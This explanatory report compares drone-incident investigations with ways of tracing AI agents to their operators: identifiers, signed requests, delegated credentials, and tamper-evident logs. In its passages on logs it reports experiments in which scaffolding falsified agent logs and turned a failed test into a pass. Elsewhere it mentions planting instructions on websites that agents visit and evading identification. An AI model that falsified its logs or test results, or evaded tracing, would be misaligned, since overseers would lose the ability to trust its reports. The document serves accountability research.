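| Palisades fire, 2025 | Fragments and a damaged wing | The pilot | The fragments |
| Copenhagen, 2025 | Neither confirmed nor ruled out | None | |
| Leipzig, 2026 | Recovered drone and antenna | Two suspects | DNA on the antenna for one; travel and intelligence for the other |

Investigators had hardware in all three cases with a named person and in none of the other four. At Newport News, though, the student was identified mainly because his drone got stuck in a tree, which kept him at the scene long enough to meet witnesses. Investigators then used the drone to prove what he had photographed.

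These cases offer less evidence that purchase records help identify a drone's operator. A serial number can lead to a shop and then to a buyer, but police at Newport News already knew the student's name, and the published evidence from Leipzig does not include a sale.

Of the recovered drones, one hit an aircraft, one hit a tree, and one carried a detonator that failed. A pilot who brings the drone home leaves nothing to recover, so physical evidence is more likely to lead to pilots whose flights go wrong. Trying to bring a drone down may not help. At a Danish air station on 26 September, soldiers used jamming and once a shotgun against suspected drones over about six hours, and nobody found a crashed drone afterwards.

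Live detection can work better when police prepare for it, as they did at the Super Bowls, whereas the airports at Gatwick and Copenhagen had to respond to unexpected reports.

### Third lesson: public pressure produces false accusations

Twelve armed officers went to the Gaits' home while the Gatwick closures were national news. The couple owned no drones and had been at work during the reported sightings, according to *Gatwick Airport drone arrest couple to receive £200,000 police payout* (Giordano, 2020). Police still held them for 36 hours, and national newspapers published their names and photographs.

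The couple sued for wrongful arrest and false imprisonment. Sussex Police settled out of court for £55,000 in compensation and £145,000 in legal costs, according to The National's *Couple wrongly arrested over Gatwick drones awarded compensation*. The chief constable apologised but defended the detention. In a statement quoted by DRONELIFE, he argued that releasing Mr Gait while he was still under investigation might have been worse for him.

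This argument has some merit, since a suspect whom police have cleared is better off than one who waits months for a decision. But it only justifies clearing people quickly, and police could presumably have confirmed with an employer where the couple had been without holding them for 36 hours.

Even if a lone pilot had been among the 96 people of interest, a detective picking a name at random would have had about a 1% chance of being right. Police need much better evidence than a place on such a list before they arrest someone, and the public attention makes a mistaken arrest more harmful to the person arrested.

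Gatwick is the only one of these incidents with a known wrongful arrest, so it can't show how often pressure leads to one. Danish police were also under pressure, with their prime minister talking about an attack on the country, but they named nobody. The pressure at Gatwick makes the mistake easier to understand, but officers might have made it anyway.

### Fourth lesson: missing evidence gets read as proof of a skilled or foreign adversary

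The day after Copenhagen Airport closed, police had no suspect but said the drones' pilot was "a capable operator" who wanted to show off (TimesLIVE, *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by 'capable operator', Danish police say*, 2025). On 29 September a senior officer told local mayors that nothing suggested the flights were meant to cause real harm, according to minutes from Københavns Politi (2025). Police were describing the skill and intentions of someone whose existence they still could not confirm nine months later. When the case closed, *Dronerne over Københavns Lufthavn* (Poulsen, 2026) reported that police regretted some of their wording about the drones.

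At Langley, an estimate came to be reported as fact. According to The Jerusalem Post, General Mark Kelly relied on information from another official when he estimated that the first drone was about 20 feet long and flew faster than 100 miles an hour. If the figures came from someone watching lights at night, the distance problem from Borris applies, and an object at a tenth of the assumed distance would have a tenth of the estimated size and speed. Fox News' *Mystery drones over US military base had to be from nation-state actors* nevertheless refers simply to "20-foot-long drones", and its headline gives a retired officer's view that a state must have been responsible.

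Finding nothing is weak evidence for a skilled operator because investigators would also expect to find nothing in less alarming cases. Suppose, for illustration, that they find no trace of a skilled operator 95% of the time, no trace of a careless hobbyist 80% of the time, and always find nothing when there was no drone. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds of a skilled operator against a hobbyist by only $0.95/0.80 \approx 1.2$. It multiplies the odds of a skilled operator against no drone by 0.95, which slightly favours there having been no drone.

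Officials who suspect states do have other evidence, though much of it concerns the general threat. Denmark's military intelligence service judges that Russia is waging a hybrid war against NATO, a campaign of sabotage and other hostile acts short of open war. Justice Minister Nicolai Wammen pointed to cyberattacks on European airports, airspace restrictions in Poland and an approaching EU summit in Copenhagen. This context is a good reason to take a report seriously and to suspect Russia more than one would in quieter times, but it is not evidence that a drone was over the airport on 22 September. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident an attack but did not directly blame Russia, which denied involvement.

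Wammen also said that in hybrid warfare "the adversary does not reveal itself", and that some questions may never be answered. Both points are reasonable, but a lack of answers is not evidence that an adversary was involved.

Guillot told U.S. senators that the main threat from drones over military bases was "detection and perhaps surveillance of sensitive capabilities", according to The War Zone's *Drones Over U.S. Bases May Be Threatening Spy Flights*. Flights over an air base on 17 nights are harder to explain as one hobbyist's mistake than a single flight would be. The pattern is consistent with surveillance, but the Pentagon has published nothing connecting the flights to a particular country.

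Within two days of the Leipzig incident, Dobrindt spoke of "foreign powers" and highly professional perpetrators, according to Abendzeitung's *Sprengstoff-Drohne am Flughafen* (2026). Danish officials had said similar things the year before, but Dobrindt had much more evidence. Police had found a drone with explosives beside an aircraft belonging to a country at war with Russia. In ABC News' *Explosive drone at German airport linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026), a US intelligence source made that link before Germany's formal accusation, and the leaked files later supported it. The description "highly professional" fits less well, because two of the three drones never got past take-off and someone left DNA on the antenna.

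## Identifiers for AI agents

An agent identifier is a label that links a single agent instance to its operator. Other parties can read it and, in stronger versions, check it cryptographically. It resembles the serial number in a drone's Remote ID broadcast. The label has to travel with the agent's messages because an agent, unlike a drone, leaves no wreckage for investigators to recover.

### What an identifier contains and who can read it

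In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. They left much of the design open. An image could carry the identifier in a watermark, and a request to a website could carry it in a header, a line of technical information sent with the request. In a bank transfer, the bank, the payee or both might be able to read it. The identifier could point to a particular agent or show only that some agent was involved.

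They also suggested linking each identifier to an "agent card" that describes the underlying system, the instance's tools and goals, and the people and companies behind it. If victims reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could match the identifier in the transactions to its card. The regulator could then ask the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

Later that year, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed a more definite design in *IDs for AI Systems*. Their identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance, which they treat as roughly one chat session with one user. The company running the agent issues the identifier and attaches information such as safety documentation and past incidents. A saved session keeps its identifier when the user reopens it. If an agent starts other agents, their identifiers link back to the original.

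Suppose an agent makes scam calls through several sub-agents. If the phone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the call record, police can follow the links to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might be able to do the same with internet addresses, so the identifier may only save time. A user can also break the link by copying the text of one session into a new one.

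How far a label helps depends on what it identifies:

| What the label identifies | What it tells apart | Who could get from the label to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Model or product | One company's agents from another's | Nobody, without further records |
| Agent instance or session | One running copy from the rest | The company running the agent, through its account records |
| Customer account | One customer's agents from another's | The company that holds the account |
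| Person or organisation | One legal identity from another | Anyone allowed to read the label |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats the last row as a separate step called identity binding, in which someone checks a person's or company's legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when necessary, as internet providers do with subscribers' details in criminal investigations.

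Other designs make the operator's name public. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, where each record has a public profile and lists a linked human operator. Researchers generally want their names on their work, but someone whose agent books medical appointments has good reason to keep their name private.

### Signed web requests

Anyone can copy an identifier that is only a label. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues list three forms of cheating: altering an identifier in transit, inventing one, and attaching a genuine one to a different agent. A digital signature makes all three harder.

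The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is adapting an existing signature standard for bots. Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google, set out the method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*:

1. The company running the agent generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
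2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file on its website.
3. For each request, the agent's software lists the parts that the signature will cover, adds a creation time and an expiry time, and signs the result with the private key. Three headers carry the signature, the list of what it covers and the directory's address.
4. The receiving website fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and uses the public key to check the signature.

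If $m$ is the text that the signature covers, the agent's software and the website compute

$$s=\mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\,m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\,m,\,s)$$

The check fails if $m$ has changed or if $s$ came from a different private key.

A valid signature therefore shows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered text. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another, and the protocol is not designed to prevent this. A signature also does not prove that an AI system is acting, because, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out, a simple script can use an authenticated agent identity.

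The evidence also depends on what the signature covers. It may cover the website's domain name, the directory's address and the signature's creation and expiry times, but not the page requested or the message sent. Anyone who sees such a request can reuse its signature on the same website with different content until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, and the signature in their sample request lasts about three hours. The draft also allows, but does not require, an agent to sign a digest, a short code calculated from the message, which makes any change to the message detectable.

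Anyone who steals the private key can sign as the company. The company should then remove the public key from its directory, but the protocol has no way to alert websites, so they keep accepting the key until they refresh their copies of the directory. In the draft's sample directory, a copy stays fresh for up to a day. If a company took three days to notice the theft and remove the key, the thief could use it for up to about four days.

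*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) warns that investigators who rely too heavily on identifiers could accuse innocent users who lack the expertise to show what went wrong. It recommends against treating an identifier as sole or conclusive evidence.

Signatures are also harder to check months later, because the public key may no longer be published. The key in the sample directory is valid for 30 days, and Meunier and Major advise companies to remove expired keys. Researchers took 103 days to link the agents on the German wiki to OpenAI. If those agents had signed their edits in May, someone would have had to save the signatures and the public key at the time for researchers to check them later. A website that wants to use signatures as evidence, and not just to filter traffic, has to keep the signed content, the headers and the key together.

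### Delegated credentials

A signed request can identify the company behind an agent without revealing anything about the user. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group deliberately leaves users out of its scope, according to its charter. A delegated credential also identifies the user and specifies what the agent may do on that user's behalf.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built on two existing protocols. OAuth lets someone give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. In an example from the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* charter (2026), a photo-printing site can fetch a customer's private pictures without gaining control of the rest of the account. OpenID Connect adds information about who is logging in, and is the basis of many "sign in with" buttons.

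Suppose a customer wants an agent to handle a complaint to a shop:

1. The customer logs in to an identity provider such as Google, which issues a signed token with information about the customer.
2. The customer registers the agent with the provider. A second token gives the agent a unique identifier and may describe its abilities and limits. Software could do this in the background when the customer creates the agent.
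3. The customer signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, states what the agent may do and sets an expiry date.
4. The agent presents its credentials to the shop, which checks them with the provider before granting access.

South and colleagues recommend defining an agent's permissions mainly by the resources it can use. For example, an agent "may read the order history but not the payment details". Ordinary software can enforce a rule like that exactly, even if somebody tricks the agent. Instructions in everyday language are easier to write but more ambiguous. A language model could translate them into strict rules for the customer to approve, though people who see too many approval requests tend to approve them without reading them.

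The shop still has to enforce the limits, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes. When the agent passes part of the job to another agent, cryptography can prevent the second from receiving wider permissions than the first.

A valid credential shows that the identity provider recognises the user's account and the agent, and that someone with the user's signing key granted the stated permissions. It establishes the user's legal name only if the provider has checked it, and South and colleagues would allow a credential based on an email account. It also can't show that the account holder was the person using the account.

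An agent can also behave badly within its permissions. For example, an agent permitted to write to customer service can send abusive messages. If the agent does exceed its permissions, the user may point to the credential and deny having authorised the act. That defence would be fair if a stranger had hijacked the agent, but a careless user could make the same argument.

South and colleagues acknowledge that the identity provider could also track a user's agents across many services. They suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user. Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that the user stores and shows selectively, so no single provider has to handle every use. Both options make the system more complicated.

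### Abuse at a shop and on a mailing list

In a hypothetical case, a man tells a commercial agent to complain about a late parcel and then stops paying attention. The agent sends abusive messages through the shop's web form, then emails more abuse to a mailing list for the shop's customers. The man pays the agent company with his own card and has not tried to hide.

The shop checks signatures, so it learns within seconds which company's address published the key. It can block that address, but that would also block the company's other customers. To stop only this agent, it has to ask the company.

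The shop sends the company the messages, their times and their signatures. If the signatures cover a digest of each message, the company has strong evidence that its own key signed the abusive text. If they cover only the shop's domain name, the shop could have attached any text to a genuine signature, so the company would have to check the complaint against its own records.

The protocol lets an agent sign additional headers, one of which could contain an instance identifier. The company can use that identifier to find the right session directly, and then the man's account. Without it, staff have to search by time and destination, which may return several sessions if many customers are writing to the same shop. The company can suspend the account at once, but would probably want a court order before giving the shop his name.

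A delegated credential would help the shop more directly, because the shop could block the man's pseudonym without blocking anyone else's agents. The shop would also know which identity provider to name when requesting a court order.

The mailing list receives none of this. The IETF group's work does not cover email, and the list does not check signatures. Its moderator has the messages and a sender's address, but nothing that identifies an agent or the agent company. The mail service may know who opened the account. If the agent opened it through a web page that checked and stored signatures, the mail service may also be able to identify the agent company.

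The moderator might instead hear about the shop's complaint and notice the same phrases. The match would be a reason to contact the agent company, but it would be weak evidence by itself because anyone on the list could have copied the wording.

An identifier helps only when the agent sends one and the recipient keeps it. In a hypothetical case where agents signed 60% of harmful messages, and recipients checked and stored half of those signatures, 30% of the messages would leave usable evidence. Agent companies can't solve the problem alone because the result also depends on recipients. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues likewise observe that identifiers are useful only if other parties can recognise them.

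### Anonymity and targeting

Measures that make it easier to find the man in the example may also make it easier to find a whistleblower who uses an agent to contact a journalist. In the same paper, Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could discourage whistleblowing and new ideas and expose people to doxxing, the publication of private details to invite harassment.

Their proposed intermediary is a reasonable answer to part of this. The shop would see a pseudonym, and only the intermediary could match it to a name, under conditions fixed in law. The FAA's session IDs for drones follow the same principle. This protects users from curious strangers, but much less from a thief who copies the intermediary's database or a government that demands the names. Chan and colleagues had raised both risks in *IDs for AI Systems*.

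Even a pseudonym can expose its user if it stays the same long enough. An agent that shops, reads and writes letters for someone leaves a detailed record of that person's habits. Attackers could use leaked records to choose wealthy targets, then plant malicious instructions on websites that the targets' agents often visit. Advertisers and political campaigns could try to influence the agent and, through it, the user.

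If an agent used a different pseudonym on each website, this kind of tracking would be harder, but two victims could no longer tell from its identifiers that the same agent had harmed them both. Only the company that issued the pseudonyms could connect the two complaints, so investigators would depend on its records and its willingness to search them.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF, goes further by having a trusted party, called an anchor, vouch for a bot without revealing which of the anchor's customers it belongs to. A website can distinguish one anchor from another, but it can't use the authentication to block a single bot or link two visits by the same bot. In the example, the shop could not even establish that all the abusive messages came from one agent.

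That strongly protects both the whistleblower and the abuser. A pseudonym that a court can unmask protects the whistleblower less, but it lets the court identify the abuser. It seems the better choice for agents that can contact strangers or spend money. For an agent that only reads public pages, there is much less reason to record anyone's identity.

### Adoption and standards in late 2026

Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agent products for the 2025 index and found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests. The makers of BrowserUse, by contrast, advertised an agent that could bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

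Companies that filter web traffic have shown more interest. Cloudflare runs one programme for registered bots and another for agents that sign their requests, according to *Proof-of-Agentness*. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that bot-detection companies have begun to implement Web Bot Auth.

The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* standard is behind schedule. The working group's history page shows that its charter was approved on 23 October 2025, with April 2026 as the target for submitting the main specifications. The signing method became an official working-group draft only on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's record of the document. The draft can still change, and it expires in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

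A website can learn little about an agent from its signatures alone, so a separate draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes adding a standard description. This card would list the agent's identity, purpose, expected number of requests, and keys. The agent's company would supply these details itself, so the website would have to judge whether they are true.

Work on delegated credentials is at an earlier stage. The IETF approved a new charter for its OAuth group in June 2026. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026) ballot page shows that one reviewer in May welcomed the group's plan to extend OAuth to automated agents acting for users. Some tools already use OAuth this way. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting agents to tools and data, supports OAuth 2.1, the newer version of OAuth.

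In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) centre that develops practical cybersecurity guidance began a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, according to Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) in *Who Governs the Machine?*. They expect authoritative US standards to follow. The project has so far produced a concept paper and a summary of the comments on it (both cited in *Agent Authenticator*, 2026), neither of which requires anyone to identify an agent.

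Payment companies have a more immediate reason to act, because shops want to know that a purchase is genuine before they send the goods. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which a user's signed authorisation applies to a particular transaction, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. Agents that make purchases may therefore have to identify themselves well before any law requires it, but an agent can insult someone without using these systems.

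### Who decides which agents get in

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a possible two-tier web in which websites give identified agents more access and restrict anonymous ones. Whoever decides which identities are valid would have considerable power over the agent business.

The IETF group considered this risk from the start. Its *DRAFT Charter* warned against creating new "choke points" around the identity of non-browser software. Under the approved charter, the group is to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address the effects on the openness of the web.

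Meunier and Major's design answers part of the objection. Anyone who controls a web address can publish a key there and start signing, without registering or making arrangements with each website first. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made website security certificates easy to get by automating the process.

But an open standard doesn't oblige a website to admit everyone who follows it. The owner of a small shop is unlikely to research hundreds of unfamiliar signing addresses, and will probably accept whatever list the shop's traffic filter supplies. A new developer could then have a valid signature and still be blocked. Cloudflare sells bot filtering, runs a register and employs one of the draft's two authors, so it would gain influence if websites came to treat its register as the normal test of a good agent.

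A list of approved agents can also be wrong. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often skipped the checks it claimed to make. One study found that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. The least trustworthy sites perhaps had the most to gain from a seal. Operators of harmful agents would have a similar reason to seek approval if the checks were weak.

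### Agents that do not sign

Malicious operators can avoid these schemes by choosing a company that doesn't issue identifiers or by running their own agents, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge in *IDs for AI Systems*. Websites and other services could respond by refusing unsigned agents. In the scam-call example, the phone company would require an identifier before connecting any agent to the network.

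A phone company can make that demand because its customers have to open an account. This is harder for an ordinary website because most of its unsigned visitors are people. Needham and Craig (2025), of the BBC, estimated in *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* that bots made about 23% of requests to the BBC's main website, though they cautioned that bot identification was inaccurate.

If half the bots signed their requests, an illustrative figure, 1,000 requests with that mixture would include 770 unsigned requests from people and 115 from bots. Only 13% of the unsigned requests would come from bots. If the BBC refused all unsigned requests, it would turn away nearly seven human requests for every bot request it blocked.

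Websites therefore need another way to recognise an agent before they can require a signature, but the IETF group's charter excludes work on that. Meunier and Major are equally firm that websites can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature. Drones that don't broadcast pose the same problem.

Chan and colleagues suggest that services use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to distinguish people from software, and require an identifier from visitors who fail. This could work for a while, but even in 2024 they expected that AI systems might learn to pass. More broadly, they recommend that services still admit agents without identifiers, perhaps limiting how fast those agents can act, and reserve strict requirements for activities such as large payments and contacting people.

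For the shop, this might mean letting anyone browse but requiring a signature, a customer login or proof that the sender is human before accepting a message. This would somewhat inconvenience honest customers. The shop would accept messages from a hosted agent that signs by default, and the agent would remain traceable even if its operator never thought about identification, so the scheme could catch the man with the late parcel.

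An evasive operator could borrow someone's credentials, steal a key or sign requests from a newly created address. Websites could accept only established or verified addresses, but that would also exclude honest new developers. Stricter enrolment rules would also give more power to whoever does the verifying.

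## Logs of what an agent did

An agent without an identifier still uses a model, a server and accounts, and the companies that supply them usually keep records, mainly for billing, security and debugging. An investigator therefore has to work out which records exist, who holds them and how to connect them.

### Who holds which record

| Record | Who holds it | Fields that can link it to another record |
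|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Model provider | Time, customer account, address of the calling server, text sent and returned |
| Prompts, tool calls and results | Operator, in the agent's software | Time, session identifier, text and other details of each tool call |
| Requests and posts | Affected website | Time, source address, username, text received |
| Network traffic | Hosting company | Time, addresses at both ends, customer account |
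| Payments | Bank or card company | Date, amount, payer, company paid |

The operator's record is usually the most detailed. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes session logs that contain the prompts, the model's reasoning and replies, and every tool call with its result. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) collected such logs from files that Claude, Codex and OpenClaw agents leave on the machine where they run. In the MJ Rathbun case, police would first need to know whose computer to search for such a file, and the operator may already have deleted the file.

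Even a detailed log may lack a fact that an investigator needs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message, but not which user request authorised the recipient. An investigator needs that detail to decide whether to blame the user, though a developer can often fix a fault without it.

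### Joining two records

Within one system, software can give related events a shared label. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a logging tool that puts the same trace identifier on every event in a run.

Separate systems can also record the same details independently. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent emails a document. The firm's authorisation server records a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logs the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway records its delivery at 10:02:15. All three records contain the same recipient and the same hash (or digest) of the attachment, so they refer to the same file.

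A website and a model provider normally have no shared label. Suppose a shop receives an abusive message through its web form, and the two companies compare their logs:

| Field | Shop's log | Model provider's log |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Message arrived at 14:03:22 | Model replied at 14:03:19 |
| Address | Server A | Server A |
| Session | 71 | 4C9 |
| Content | The abusive message | A tool call containing the same message |
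| Account | None | Customer 2208 |

The session numbers differ because each company assigns its own. An investigator can match the two entries by time, address and text, then find the customer account in the provider's log.

The address matches only if the same server calls the model and visits the shop. If the agent browses through a proxy, the shop records the proxy's address instead.

The text is better evidence, but the provider has to check where and when it appeared. If the shopkeeper pasted the message into a chatbot to ask for advice, the provider would find the same words in the shopkeeper's account. In the sender's account, the words should appear in the model's output at a time before the message reached the shop.

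Timing can narrow the search when the text is missing, especially if the agent acted several times. Suppose $N$ unrelated sessions are running, and each has a probability $q$ of producing a reply by coincidence in the ten seconds before any one message. If the coincidences are independent, the expected number of unrelated sessions that match all $k$ messages is

$$N q^k$$

With 100,000 sessions and $q = 0.1$, one message leaves 10,000 false matches on average, five messages leave one, and eight leave 0.001. Accurate clocks matter because if the provider has to search the whole minute before each message, $q$ rises to about 0.47, and five messages leave more than 2,000 false matches.

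These figures are illustrative, and some real sessions are more active than others. An agent that calls its model every few seconds would match almost any list of times, so a provider should not suspend an account because of timing alone. An operator who splits an agent's calls among several providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, also leaves each provider with fewer times to compare.

### Hash-chained logs

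Logs are stronger evidence if investigators can tell whether anyone has altered them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of protection. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. A hash-chained log makes changes detectable, and a digital signature lets outsiders check the log without relying on the system that produced it.

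In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the hash before it. If $e_i$ is the $i$th entry and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining the two pieces of data together. A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. Start with $h_0=0$, multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. An agent makes three payments, and somebody later changes the second from $500 to $50:

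| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Altered payment | New hash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $20 | 20 | $20 | 20 |
| 2 | $500 | 123 | $50 | 670 |
| 3 | $35 | 857 | $35 | 865 |

The third payment is the same in both versions, but its hash has changed from 857 to 865. Anyone who kept the original final hash can recalculate the chain and find that the log no longer matches. Someone could easily find another set of payments that also gives 857 under this toy rule. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cryptographers designed to make finding such a substitute impractical.

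The operator can still alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. To expose this, someone outside the operator's control must hold an earlier copy of the final hash. An auditor could keep it, or the operator could send it to a public timestamping service when each run ends.

Nian and colleagues found that checking an agent's actions before they ran and writing tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not much of an obstacle to logging.

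### False and missing entries

A hash chain can't show that a log entry was true when it was recorded. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They altered its scaffolding to omit a model reply from the log in 14 runs and to add a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the scaffolding had calculated it from the false record.

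An agent that sends three emails but logs only two can produce exactly the same log as an agent that sends only two. No test of that log alone can detect the omission, however strong the cryptography. Zhao proves a general version of this result.

Comparing an agent's log with a second record can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. In Zhao's hypothetical case, a signed agent log lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The extra email therefore does not prove that the agent's operator was responsible.

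A single authentic record can prove that an agent sent an abusive message, but an accused operator can't disprove it by producing a log without the message unless other evidence shows that the log is complete.

Dai and colleagues tested a remedy in which a separate program records the traffic between the scaffolding and the model, along with the machine's processes and file changes. The scaffolding cannot write to this record. The researchers fixed their comparison rules in advance, then applied them to logs from 84 runs with GPT-5.5 and to copies they had altered. They detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 originals.

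The model provider can supply such a record too. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from those runs, and every copy matched the outside record exactly. An operator who edits the files on a home computer can't change the provider's copy. Unlike a victim, however, the researchers were retrieving their own calls and already knew which ones to request.

The provider's log also includes any false information that the scaffolding gives the model. In another experiment, the scaffolding changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the operator's log. The record of model traffic therefore showed a pass as well. A separate record of processes included the test's original exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a failure had occurred. A provider's log is therefore good evidence of what a model received and returned,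 but weaker evidence of what happened on the operator's machine or at the affected website.

### How complete agent logs are in practice

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three kept an append-only log. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company gave the same result for 15 of the 16.

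Ordinary software faults can also leave gaps in logs. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, SWE-agent's logs lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

The researchers judged that 33 (9%) of the study's 365 unaltered logs would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent. They tested only five agents, on coding tasks that took up to seven minutes, so the rate may be quite different for an agent that works for days and writes to strangers.

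Careful reading is a poor way to find such faults. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the logs that the researchers had altered and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

Nian and colleagues also report that existing tools often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. An agent might try to send an email, run into a policy check, change the wording and then obtain a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an investigator can't tell whether the operator approved a harmless correction or helped the agent get around a rule.

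### Agents that hand work to other agents

Suppose a customer asks company X's agent to handle a complaint. That agent passes the correspondence to company Y's agent, which uses company Z's agent to send the messages. If a message is abusive, the recipient's evidence may lead to Z, but only X knows who the customer is. To trace the message back to X, investigators would need Z's record of the request from Y, then Y's record of the request from X.

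*Agentic process evidence* includes an optional log field for this purpose, which identifies the parent session that started the logged session. An identifier that X assigned is useful to Y only if X sends it and Y stores it. Every company must also keep its records long enough. If X and Z keep theirs for six months but Y deletes its own after 30 days, the link between X and Z is lost when Y's records are deleted.

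Logs of what an agent did are often missing. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, says interactions between agents are typically opaque, unlogged and hard to reconstruct. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that agents pass credentials from one to the next with little cryptographic checking.

Srinivasan proposes a legal duty to log every handoff, including which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. This would help a court divide responsibility among X, Y and Z. It might not identify the customer, because the proposed fields name each agent's developer but not its operator. Adding the parent session's identifier to the log would let investigators follow the chain to X, whose account records could identify the customer without Y or Z learning the name.

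### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains three relevant duties, all limited to "high-risk" systems. Those systems are mainly ones intended for uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and ones that serve as safety components of regulated products.

The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It does not require makers of other high-risk agents to record message recipients or parent sessions.

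activeMind.legal's *Article 19* text requires a system's provider to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This may be a different company from the model provider. The European Commission's *Article 26* text sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, may change either period.

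None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (*Article 113*). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply in any case, according to the official text on EUR-Lex.

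An ordinary personal agent usually falls outside all three articles, because booking travel or posting on a forum is not normally a high-risk use. Purely personal use also remains exempt from the deployer duties after the amendments (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act also still excludes research and testing before a system's release, except for testing in real-world conditions.

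Open-source software also has an exemption, but it makes little difference to logging. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that the exemption does not cover high-risk systems, so an open-source agent that screens job applicants would still need logs. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which contributed code, would probably not need them even if its software were proprietary.

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This may make an operator easier to sue, but it doesn't require anyone to keep logs. Srinivasan, who discusses AB 316, argues that the law still doesn't mandate tracing agents across companies.

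### Retention and privacy

A provider that logs every model call also stores private conversations, company documents and perhaps the contents of users' files. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use such records for excessive surveillance.

Some providers have responded by offering business customers little or no logging. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found that Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. In all five 2026 cases described earlier, linking the first harmful act to an operator took longer than 72 hours. When the link was made, a 30-day log would still have contained that act in two cases, a 90-day log in four, and a six-month log in all five. The sample is small, and it is favourable because it leaves out every agent that nobody has traced. But it suggests that keeping logs for a few days is not enough unless victims complain very quickly.

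Longer retention exposes more conversations to theft. A six-month store holds roughly six times as many as a 30-day store. Providers can instead check calls as they happen without storing them, but this catches only behaviour that looks harmful at the time. A filter might block an abusive message but allow millions of price queries that each look ordinary and together overload a website.

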